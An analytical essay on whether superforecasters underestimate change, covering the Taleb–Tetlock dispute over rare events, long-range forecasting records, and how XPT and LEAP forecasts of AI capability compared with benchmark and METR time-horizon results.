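Tetlock has argued with Nassim Nicholas Taleb about rare events for more than a decade, though they began as co-authors. Taleb is a former options trader known for his work on extreme events. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguished yes-or-no predictions from real exposures, where the size of the loss varies, and warned that yes-or-no predictions capture these exposures poorly. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) called superforecasting a "masquerade" and said that using tournaments to assess extreme risks violates elementary probability theory.

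Behind the insult is a precise claim. Let P(K) be the probability that some loss X, such as the deaths in an epidemic, exceeds a threshold K. Let G(K) be the part of the expected loss that comes from events above that threshold. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, relate the two as follows:

G(K) = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

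Tournament forecasters estimate P(K). Multiplying that estimate by the threshold K gives the first term, but the second can be much larger. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an epidemic kills more than 10,000 people. The first term is then 100 expected deaths. If the probability of exceeding x falls off as a power law, x to the power −α, the second term equals the first divided by (α − 1). With α = 2 it adds 100 deaths, and with α = 1.1 it adds 1,000. At α = 1 or below it is infinite, and Taleb and his co-authors estimate that α is below 1 for both pandemics and wars. An epidemic can't kill more people than exist, so the real figure is finite, but it depends almost entirely on the very largest events. Someone could therefore forecast P(K) very well and still know nothing useful about G(K).

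This is a serious objection to using yes-or-no forecasts for pandemics. It also applies to the XPT's catastrophe question, because "more than 10% of humans dead" covers everything from 800 million deaths to eight billion. It has almost no force against the extinction question, where the threshold is a surviving population of under 5,000. At that threshold nearly everyone is already dead, and the loss of life can't get much larger. The second term is close to zero, so the probability matters most.

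Tetlock and colleagues reply that the programme was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have answers, not to measure extreme risks. They concede that there are "sound statistical reasons" to expect the benefits of superforecasting methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events", and that neither side knows at what point this would happen. Nobody had tested whether the methods for choosing and training superforecasters produce people who can cope with extreme risks.

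In the illustrative figures from their reply, superforecasters who catch half of all real events also raise false alarms on 16% of the occasions when nothing happens, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. For events that happen 20% of the time, 44% of the superforecasters' alarms would be genuine, compared with 29% of the ordinary forecasters'. If the same skill carried over to an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance, about one superforecaster alarm in 320 would be genuine, compared with one in 620. The superforecasters' alarms would still be nearly twice as likely to be genuine, but neither group's alarms would be much use by themselves.

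There is evidence that good forecasters make useful distinctions between low probabilities. Mellers, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and others studied how much accuracy geopolitical forecasts lose when coarse categories or phrases such as "unlikely" replace exact numbers. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. But the work belongs to the same research programme, whose organisers aimed for events with at least a 10% chance. It supports taking the difference between 1% and 5% seriously, but gives much weaker support for trusting the difference between 0.38% and 3% for an event that has never happened.

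Tetlock and colleagues also have a good answer to anyone who would rather do without probabilities. Nobody can guard against every disaster that someone can describe, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, and deciding which to take seriously already involves a judgement about how likely they are. Taleb and his co-authors had themselves allowed that some claims of risk are frivolous. Tetlock's side asks what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 on hearing that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. Taleb's side asks what practical difference it would make to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. A tenfold change is much easier to defend than a two-point one, so the two examples hardly meet. (The rest of the exchange concerned the returns of Taleb's hedging strategies and why superforecasters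 weren't rich.)

Taleb's argument and Tetlock's concession, like FRI's caveat about unfamiliar questions, are reasons to trust the 0.38% estimate less, but they do not show that it is too low.

### When the wording changes the answer

People also find it hard to put very small probabilities into numbers, and the form of the question can greatly change their answers. In a survey alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction. When people answered in percentages, their estimates were around 5%. When the question asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of very unlikely events, the estimates were about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

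People who answer in percentages may think of 1% as a tiny number and stop there, while those who have just read the odds of dying from lightning have seen much smaller numbers. Neither wording is neutral, and the survey can't show which answer is closer to what people believe, if they had any definite belief before being asked.

An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but was probably smaller among the XPT's main participants. Most of the experts had already formed views on the risks, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The argument is reasonable, but even an effect with only a sixth as many orders of magnitude would change an estimate almost tenfold, more than the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. Both groups answered the same questions, so the wording would not create a gap between them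 unless it affected one group more than the other. It could still make both medians far too high or too low.

If answering in percentages raised superforecasters' estimates, as it seems to have done with the public, their real estimate of extinction from AI would be below 0.38%. If the selection argument is right, the 0.38% figure is too low. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low.

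FRI made this a research priority after the tournament. The discussion under *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* divides the work into measuring how reliably people handle small probabilities and finding ways of asking that reduce their errors. One commenter suggested recalculating the XPT results after excluding participants who handle small numbers badly, or giving them less weight. Another possibility is to have people compare an unfamiliar risk with others whose frequencies are known. For example, researchers could ask a forecaster who gives extinction from AI a 0.38% chance whether it is really about as likely as a familiar event with that probability. This would test whether the number matches what the forecaster believes, but not whether the belief is correct.

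Small probabilities can also contradict one another, and this can be detected without waiting until 2100. Molly Hickman, who worked at FRI before joining the forecasting site Metaculus, gives an example in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which they consider 1% likely. Those numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Even a professional can easily make this mistake, and a questionnaire could catch it by asking for all three numbers.

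Hickman mainly proposes tracking who is consistently wrong about AI over shorter periods. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by the pace of progress has little credibility when they dismiss AI's dangers, and someone who keeps expecting breakthroughs that don't come has little credibility either. Tetlock and his XPT colleagues had likewise suggested using tournaments to follow the short-run events that might lead to a catastrophe. Questions about such events are common enough to score, and many are directly about whether the status quo will hold.

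## How forecasters did when the status quo broke and over long horizons

If selection left superforecasters prone to expecting too little change, the same bias should appear in their forecasts outside AI, many of which have already resolved. Britain's vote to leave the European Union, the spread of COVID-19 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine are three obvious cases to check.

### Brexit, COVID-19 and Ukraine

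Before Britain's referendum on 23 June 2016, superforecasters regularly published their estimated chance of a Leave win. According to Western Independent's *Not so Superforecasting* (2016), a critical blog post, the estimate never rose above about 40% and stood at 24% on polling day. Leave won with 52% of the vote. Polls had pointed to a very close result for most of June, and the post suggests that superforecasters discounted them too heavily because pollsters had done badly at the 2015 general election.

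Good Judgment Open, the public site from which new superforecasters come, let anyone answer the same question. On its *Will a majority of voters in Britain's upcoming referendum elect to remain* (2016), a crowd of 1,740 people finished at 25% for Leave. This largely unselected crowd was about as far off as the superforecasters, so it is hard to attribute the superforecasters' miss to how they were selected.

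Two years earlier, superforecasters had confidently and correctly predicted that Scotland would stay in the United Kingdom, although the polls were very close. A Financial Times journalist suggested to Tetlock that Brexit made the Scottish success look like luck. Tetlock replied that this would be plausible if superforecasters had forecast only those two votes, but they had a much longer record. A critic could answer that they leaned toward the status quo both times and the status quo happened to hold once.

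The COVID-19 forecast was a worse miss. On 20 February 2020, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the World Health Organization (WHO) would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. Their forecast was the same two weeks later, according to the Winton Centre's *New blog*, an announcement from a Cambridge group that studies risk communication. By 13 March they had raised it to 13%, according to the consultancy Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). They gave 86% to a total between 100,000 and 200,000, down from a peak of 96% in early March. The WHO's count had passed 200,000 a day before the deadline, according to Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020).

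The WHO had counted only 2,798 cases when that question opened in January, so superforecasters did expect enormous growth, but they underestimated how long it would continue. In an epidemic, "no change" can mean the same number of new cases each day or the same percentage growth, and the two soon diverge. By 12 March the WHO had counted 125,288 cases, about 7,000 more than the day before. Another 7,000 a day would have brought the total to about 181,000 by 20 March. Growth at the same daily rate of 5.9% would have brought it to about 198,000, and the rate was rising. Someone who extended the curve would have put the chance of reaching 200,000 at roughly 50%, so the 13% forecast looks too low even without hindsight.

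On 26 March 2020, Tetlock told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* that simple extrapolation was proving hard to beat in a COVID-19 tournament his team was running. He said the skill lay in knowing when a trend would speed up, slow down or change direction. He later argued that superforecasters had often done better than scientists once the crisis was under way. Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19* quotes him as saying that experts had been "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger" but might be less adept at adapting to events. This is a fair defence for a pandemic, in which a forecaster can update every week for a year. It is weaker for extinction, where the warning has to come first and there may be no later chance to recover.

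Public forecasts of an invasion of Ukraine rose for more than two months before it happened in February 2022. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave an invasion a 35% chance on 12 December, 52% on 18 January and 75% on 19 February, according to Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022). Their forecast was 89% just before the invasion began.

Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, was more doubtful. He told 80,000 Hours (2022) that his answer in January had been "probably not", because he thought an invasion made no sense for Russia, and that other good forecasters he knew had reasoned the same way. Clay Graubard, a forecaster who eventually spent eight or nine hours a day on the question, had put the chance of an invasion at 62% around the start of that month. *Ukraine Warcasting* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) rated Metaculus's performance above that of Good Judgment's superforecasters, but noted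 that question wording might explain the difference. Wording could matter a great deal. For example, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) counted an invasion only if at least 50,000 Russian troops entered the country, so a smaller push into the Donbas would not have counted.

De Neufville describes his error as mirror imaging, or assuming that other people see a situation as you do. This differs from assuming that nothing will change. He expected Vladimir Putin to do what seemed sensible for Russia, which happened to favour peace. He also said forecasts at organisations like Good Judgment sometimes change slowly because forecasters have full-time jobs and children. Slow updating could also explain part of the COVID-19 miss, but it would matter much less for a question about 2100 that people had four months to think about.

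### What a fair test would need

After the referendum, Good Judgment Open's *What did you learn from the outcome of Britain's referendum* (2016) asked users whether Brexit had been an unlikely event that happened to occur or whether most of them had underestimated its chances. A single vote can't settle this, because events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 24% should happen about one time in four. Giving 3% to something that happens looks worse. But a well-calibrated forecaster who gives 3% to each of 23 unrelated events has about an even chance of seeing at least one occur, and superforecasters answer hundreds of questions.

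Famous upheavals are also an unrepresentative sample, because people remember them for what changed. A list of missed upheavals leaves out the coups, crashes and wars that superforecasters thought fairly likely but that never happened. Take the earlier example of an unbiased forecaster who correctly gives change a 5% chance on three-quarters of questions and 65% on the rest. On the questions where change happens, this forecaster gave it an average chance of only 54%, and just 5% on nearly a fifth of them. A critic who looked only at those questions would see a strong bias toward the status quo. On the questions where nothing changes, the forecaster gave change an average chance of 12%, which would look alarmist if those were the only questions considered.

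A fair test would therefore use all of a tournament's questions about possible change. Researchers would decide which answer counted as the status quo before looking at the outcomes, then compare the average probability forecasters gave to change with how often change happened. They would have to repeat this separately for low-probability forecasts, since an overall average can hide errors on rare events.

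They would also need many questions. Suppose a forecaster sorts questions as well as the forecaster above but gives change an average chance of 16% when it happens 20% of the time. That gap would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only with about 230 unrelated questions, far more than the three cases of Brexit, COVID-19 and Ukraine.

The analysis by Satopää and colleagues is the closest anyone has come to running this test on superforecasters. It found no clear lean a month before the outcome, on questions that stayed open for up to six months. Nobody can run the same test over 25 years, because the first superforecasters were identified only after 2011.

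### Five and ten years ahead

Superforecasters seem able to predict further ahead than other people within the range that tournaments cover. Kokotajlo reports that they were more accurate 300 days before an outcome than ordinary forecasters were at 100 days, though both horizons are under a year.

The best-known evidence on longer periods comes from Tetlock's earlier project, Expert Political Judgment, published as a book in 2005. He asked specialists to forecast political and economic events one, three and five years ahead, inside and outside their own fields. They struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and they also struggled to beat a simple extrapolation of base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

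In a passage of his 2015 book *Superforecasting* that Sempere quotes, Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of the experts' predictions had "declined toward chance five years out". He added that he, Taleb and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman agreed there was no evidence that anyone could forecast geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", such as that there would be conflicts. Some other long-range predictions would come true, but only because so many people make them.

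If that is right, a forecaster's record on short-term questions gives very little reason to trust their estimates about 2100, but the loss of accuracy doesn't show whether those estimates are too high or too low.

The 2015 statement also reflected a lack of evidence more than a finding, since the main part of Expert Political Judgment had no data beyond five years. But Tetlock had asked a few of his participants about events 10 and 25 years away, and by 2022 the outcomes were known.

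### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored those old forecasts. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years, participants estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would move or regions would break away. Fifteen of the participants specialized in nuclear proliferation and nine in borders and secession.

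Participants worked under poor conditions, spending only about a minute on each country and answering in steps of ten percentage points. Tetlock and his co-authors compared the participants' forecasts with a no-change forecast and with a base-rate forecast, which gave every case the actual frequency of change for that period. The base-rate forecast had an unfair advantage, since nobody could have known those frequencies in advance. The table gives the Brier scores.

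| Topic and period | How often change happened | No-change forecast | Base-rate forecast | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
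| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 10 and 25 years, the proliferation specialists' error was half that of the base-rate forecast or less. This is real skill far beyond the point at which Tetlock had seen no evidence of any. (The scores look better than the 0.08 that superforecasters achieved in IARPA's tournament partly because change was rarer here, which makes low scores easier to get.)

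Specialists forecast border changes no better than non-specialists did. Both groups beat the base-rate forecast by about a third at 5 and 10 years, but by only about an eighth at 25 years. The error grew two and a half times as fast as it did for proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues projected the trend forward and found that shortly after the 50-year mark, border forecasts would be no better than answering 50% to every question.

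These results also allow the comparison that a fair test of status quo bias requires, though for experts and not superforecasters. Adding the average error that Tetlock and colleagues report to the actual rate of change gives the average forecast:

| Period | Proliferation: average forecast | Proliferation: actual rate | Borders: average forecast | Borders: actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4% | 2% | 7% | 10% |
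| 10 years | 10% | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| 25 years | 18% | 12% | 20% | 23% |

Forecasters expected somewhat too little change in borders and too much nuclear proliferation, so they showed no general bias toward the status quo. There is also no sign that such a bias grew over longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers that made their fields important. But proliferation specialists exaggerated less than non-specialists, and border specialists slightly underestimated change.

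The evidence is thin, however, because India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every case of proliferation in the data. The coarse scale is a bigger problem for extinction forecasts, because participants were told to answer zero if they thought a probability was closer to zero than to 10%. Someone who believed 0.38% and someone who believed 3% would both have answered zero. About 65% of all answers were zero.

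Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether people raised their estimates enough as the period lengthened. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Someone who gives such an event a 10% chance over the next five years should therefore give it 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most participants who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too slowly, and the proliferation specialists came closest to the formula.

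Long-range forecasts could also come out too low if people stay too close to their short-range numbers. The superforecasters in the XPT showed no sign of this. If they had assumed a constant annual risk, their estimate of extinction from AI would have been about ten times as high for 2100 as for 2030. Their median rose 3,800-fold, from 0.0001% to 0.38%, so they evidently expected the danger to grow.

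### Slow change and sudden change

The researchers chose nuclear proliferation and borders because they expected forecasters to have a chance of predicting changes in them. They looked for topics where 5% to 25% of cases changed over 25 years and where people already understood the causes of change. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

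That forecaster could ask which countries had active weapons programmes, felt seriously threatened and were unlikely to give way to pressure or reassurance. They could also learn from the countries that had already built the bomb. Almost all of the specialists' advantage came from separating likely candidates, such as Pakistan, from unlikely ones, such as Sweden. Someone forecasting extinction from AI has no past cases and has to estimate the probability of a single event, so skill at ranking candidates doesn't help.

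Forecasters also have more time when what they are forecasting changes slowly. The physics of a nuclear bomb was the same in 2022 as in 1997, and a weapons programme usually takes years, often while foreign governments watch. When a technology improves quickly, last year's evidence can be a poor guide to next year's danger, so forecasts of AI benchmarks are a more relevant test.

Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change is itself unstable. They suggest that the best forecasters may be more vulnerable to this than others, because their estimates stayed closest to the constant-risk formula. They also ask whether top forecasters were "niche-adapted to quasi-normal distributions of outcomes", and so more likely to miss rare, extreme events. This is very close to the selection argument, but they leave the question open and can't answer it with their data.

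One of their questions was about the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the other participants said 13% and 18%. No country used one, so the specialists have the lower, and so better, score, 0.01 against 0.06. If a country had used one in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. The outcome doesn't show which group judged the danger correctly, because even at a risk of 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance that no country used one in those 25 years.

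The two groups gave almost the same estimate of the risk of nuclear war over the century to 2097, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record on proliferation is no reason to expect a lower long-run risk.

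## What the resolved AI questions show

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the XPT's forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had an answer by the middle of that year. Four of those questions were about what AI systems would be able to do, and they provide the clearest test of status quo bias.

### Four forecasts that were too low

Three of the four questions were about scores on standard tests. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about passages several thousand words long. The fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group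 gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the superforecasters' probability every time.

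Each figure can be read as the chance a group gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred. For a well-calibrated forecaster, such a figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, so a single figure near 10% is unremarkable, but four low figures are harder to dismiss. The superforecasters' four figures multiply to about 0.00003, and four random percentages would have a product that small only 0.8% of the time. They would have a product as small as the experts' 13% of the time.

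That calculation treats the four questions as unrelated, but better language models raised the scores on all of them, so anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong. If that one error caused all four misses, the superforecasters' result is about as surprising as a single 10% event. The probability of that result is somewhere between 0.8% and 10%, which is reason to suspect bias but not much more.

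The olympiad question also exaggerates the error, because it asked for a date and so could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI won early. If AI systems had kept failing, the question would have stayed open, and FRI could not have counted it as a case of slower progress than expected. Without the olympiad question, the averages are 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts.

The superforecasters could have expected substantial AI progress and still underestimated it. For example, if the best score on a test is 50% and has been rising by ten points a year, a no-change forecast for two years later is 50%, and extending the trend gives 70%. Someone who forecasts 65% expects a lot of progress but will still be far too low if the score reaches 85%. They may have assumed that progress would slow, known too little about what the laboratories were about to try, or made a sensible forecast just before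 an unforeseeable jump. Only the first of these explanations resembles the status quo bias that critics describe.

### Hydrogen, carbon capture and mechanical forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups overestimated improvements in climate technology on the XPT's climate questions. If they had a general habit of expecting little change, they should have underestimated progress in other technologies too.

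Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters' forecast for carbon removal was 32 times the actual amount, which is hard to reconcile with a reluctance to forecast change.

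On all six outcomes, the superforecasters expected less technological progress than the experts did, which still favours the critics. That made them more wrong than the experts about AI and less wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Someone following Sempere's rule that things change more slowly than you think would produce the same pattern. But expecting less change than experts do is a bias only if the experts don't expect too much, and they did for hydrogen and carbon capture.

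Across all the questions that FRI scored, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants. Since the superforecasters did worse than experts on the four AI outcomes, they presumably made up the ground elsewhere. Equal accuracy overall is therefore no reason to treat the two groups as equally good at forecasting AI. (Nor did people's accuracy on these questions show any significant correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.)

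FRI also compared the participants' predictions with two mechanical forecasts, one assuming no change and the other assuming every trend would continue at its current rate. Individual forecasters did not beat either.

This result does not prove status quo bias. A forecaster who always expected no change would match the no-change forecast exactly, but the participants made different forecasts. The differences did not improve their scores on average, partly because they predicted changes that never came. FRI adds that many of the questions were about quantities that move slowly or about unlikely events that did not happen, where a forecast of zero always scores best.

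The result does count against the forecasters' skill, and the comparison with the trend forecast matters more here. Extending the existing rate of change predicted outcomes at least as well as an individual participant did using everything they knew about the subject.

Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, or from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. FRI found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that they beat the trend forecast. But a median can't remove an error that most forecasters share, as they did on the AI questions. The 0.38% estimate for extinction is also a median, so it could contain a shared error too.

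A general expectation of no change fits the results of the 38 questions poorly. A tendency to underestimate unusually fast trends fits better. So does a lack of knowledge about AI, since generalists did worse than AI specialists on AI questions. But the specialists' forecasts were also too low, which a lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain.

More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI usually means a system that can match people at nearly all mental work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result could be much stronger evidence against the superforecasters than for them, because it will favour the experts by nine to one if Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists, but the superforecasters by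 only 99 to 91 if he has not.

### Did the habit persist?

Participants in the XPT made their last forecasts before ChatGPT was released. If they underestimated AI progress mainly because they knew little about AI, later forecasters should have stopped underestimating it as evidence accumulated, but if the cause was a deep-seated habit of expecting little change, later forecasters should still be underestimating it.

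FRI has been collecting the evidence to check this since mid-2025. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public. In the first few surveys, superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

Much of that difference had gone by the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers to a question that LEAP first asked nine months earlier. The question used a ten-level scale of technological importance devised by the election forecaster Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists said how likely AI was to reach each level by 2040, and FRI calculated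 the average level they expected.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These figures cover only people who answered in both 2025 and 2026. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed half the gap. In 2025, superforecasters most often picked "technology of the decade", the same level as credit cards, as AI's most likely rank. By 2026, they most often picked "technology of the century", the same level as electricity.

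Forecasters who change their minds this much in nine months are not clinging to the status quo, but such a large revision doesn't quite prove that their earlier forecasts were too low. Forecasters who use their evidence well can't predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would make it immediately. They will still revise upwards after a year of surprisingly fast progress, so a single upward revision is compatible with their having been reasonable all along. A long run of upward revisions would be stronger evidence that they were not using their evidence well.

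On two other questions, superforecasters had come to expect earlier dates than the experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach 80% reliability in 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. FRI also asked when most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI existed, defining it as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superforecasters and experts both gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it does happen, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

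In the XPT, by comparison, superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060, 14 years later than the experts did. Some of this reversal comes from the choice of experts. LEAP's panel includes many economists and policy specialists, whereas the XPT's AI experts were about 30 people recruited for their knowledge of AI. The definitions of advanced AI also differ. Even if that explains part of the shift, superforecasters changed their minds substantially, moving their date 13 years earlier in less than four years.

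### The 2026 forecasts against METR's measurements

The eight-hour question refers to the time horizon, the best-known measurement from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the human time. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate. Task length is measured in human working time, so a system with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a two-hour task.

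LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed and nearly eight months before the end of the year, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

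The forecasts implied that the record time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.5 hours at the end of December, doubling about every seven months. That is close to the average rate from 2019 to 2025. More recently, horizons had doubled about every four months, and at that rate the record would have reached about 6.4 hours. Both superforecasters and experts therefore seem to have extended the long-run trend and given little weight to the recent acceleration. This was the same kind of error as in 2022, but this time the experts made it to the same degree as the superforecasters.

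METR reported again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with tests of newer models on a harder set of tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, and a horizon at 80% is shorter than one at 50%. But 40 hours is more than eleven times the 3.5 hours that superforecasters expected.

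The result for Mythos Preview allows a more cautious comparison, since its success rate is known. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, 3.1 hours in early May becomes about 14 hours by the end of December. At the slower rate of seven months, it still becomes 6.7 hours, nearly twice the superforecasters' median. The eight-hour mark, which they expected in 2028, would have arrived in October 2026 on the faster trend and would arrive in early 2027 on the slower one. (This assumes that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, and METR has found their trends very similar.)

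People who study AI progress for a living made similar forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026, when the record was about five hours, that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra had already raised the forecast because progress might be speeding up, but not by enough. Underestimating a rapid exponential trend is therefore not unique to superforecasters.

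### How much the measurements mean

Time horizons are imprecise, especially for the longest tasks. The 12-hour estimate that changed Cotra's mind had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that errors in the human completion times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The LEAP question also resolves on METR's published figures, so an error that affects all of them equally would hardly change how well the forecasters did.

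Equal multiples on the scale are not always equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who knew this around 2024 might reasonably have expected progress to slow once systems passed 30 minutes. This can't explain why the 2026 forecasts were too low, because they started from 1.5 hours, well past that point.

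A bigger doubt is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work, since the tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's performance on their own staff's work. One reconstruction, which converts a general index of AI ability into METR's units, gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure for Google's (about 9 minutes).

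METR's newest tests also found a weakness in the models' judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

This gives superforecasters a partial defence. A forecaster who expected in 2022 that AI would improve quickly on tests but slowly at messy work where nobody can mark the answers would have had good reason to give benchmark scores little weight when predicting larger consequences. But this doesn't defend their forecasts on the XPT and LEAP questions, which were about the scores themselves, because superforecasters got those wrong.

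### From faster research to social upheaval

An estimate of extinction risk combines the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to wipe out humanity with the chance that it then does. The resolved questions test only the first part, which concerns AI capability. A person can be wrong about how soon AI will write good software and right about whether it will kill everyone, or the reverse.

Correcting only the superforecasters' timelines for advanced AI would not bring their estimate of extinction risk close to the AI experts'. The typical superforecaster in the XPT gave a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, which already implies at least a 50% chance by 2100. Raising that chance to 100% could at most double the 0.38% estimate of extinction risk from AI, to 0.76%, if AI had to reach that level before it could cause extinction and was no more dangerous once it did. Earlier arrival would leave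 more of the century for something to go wrong, but the estimate would probably still be far below the experts' 3%.

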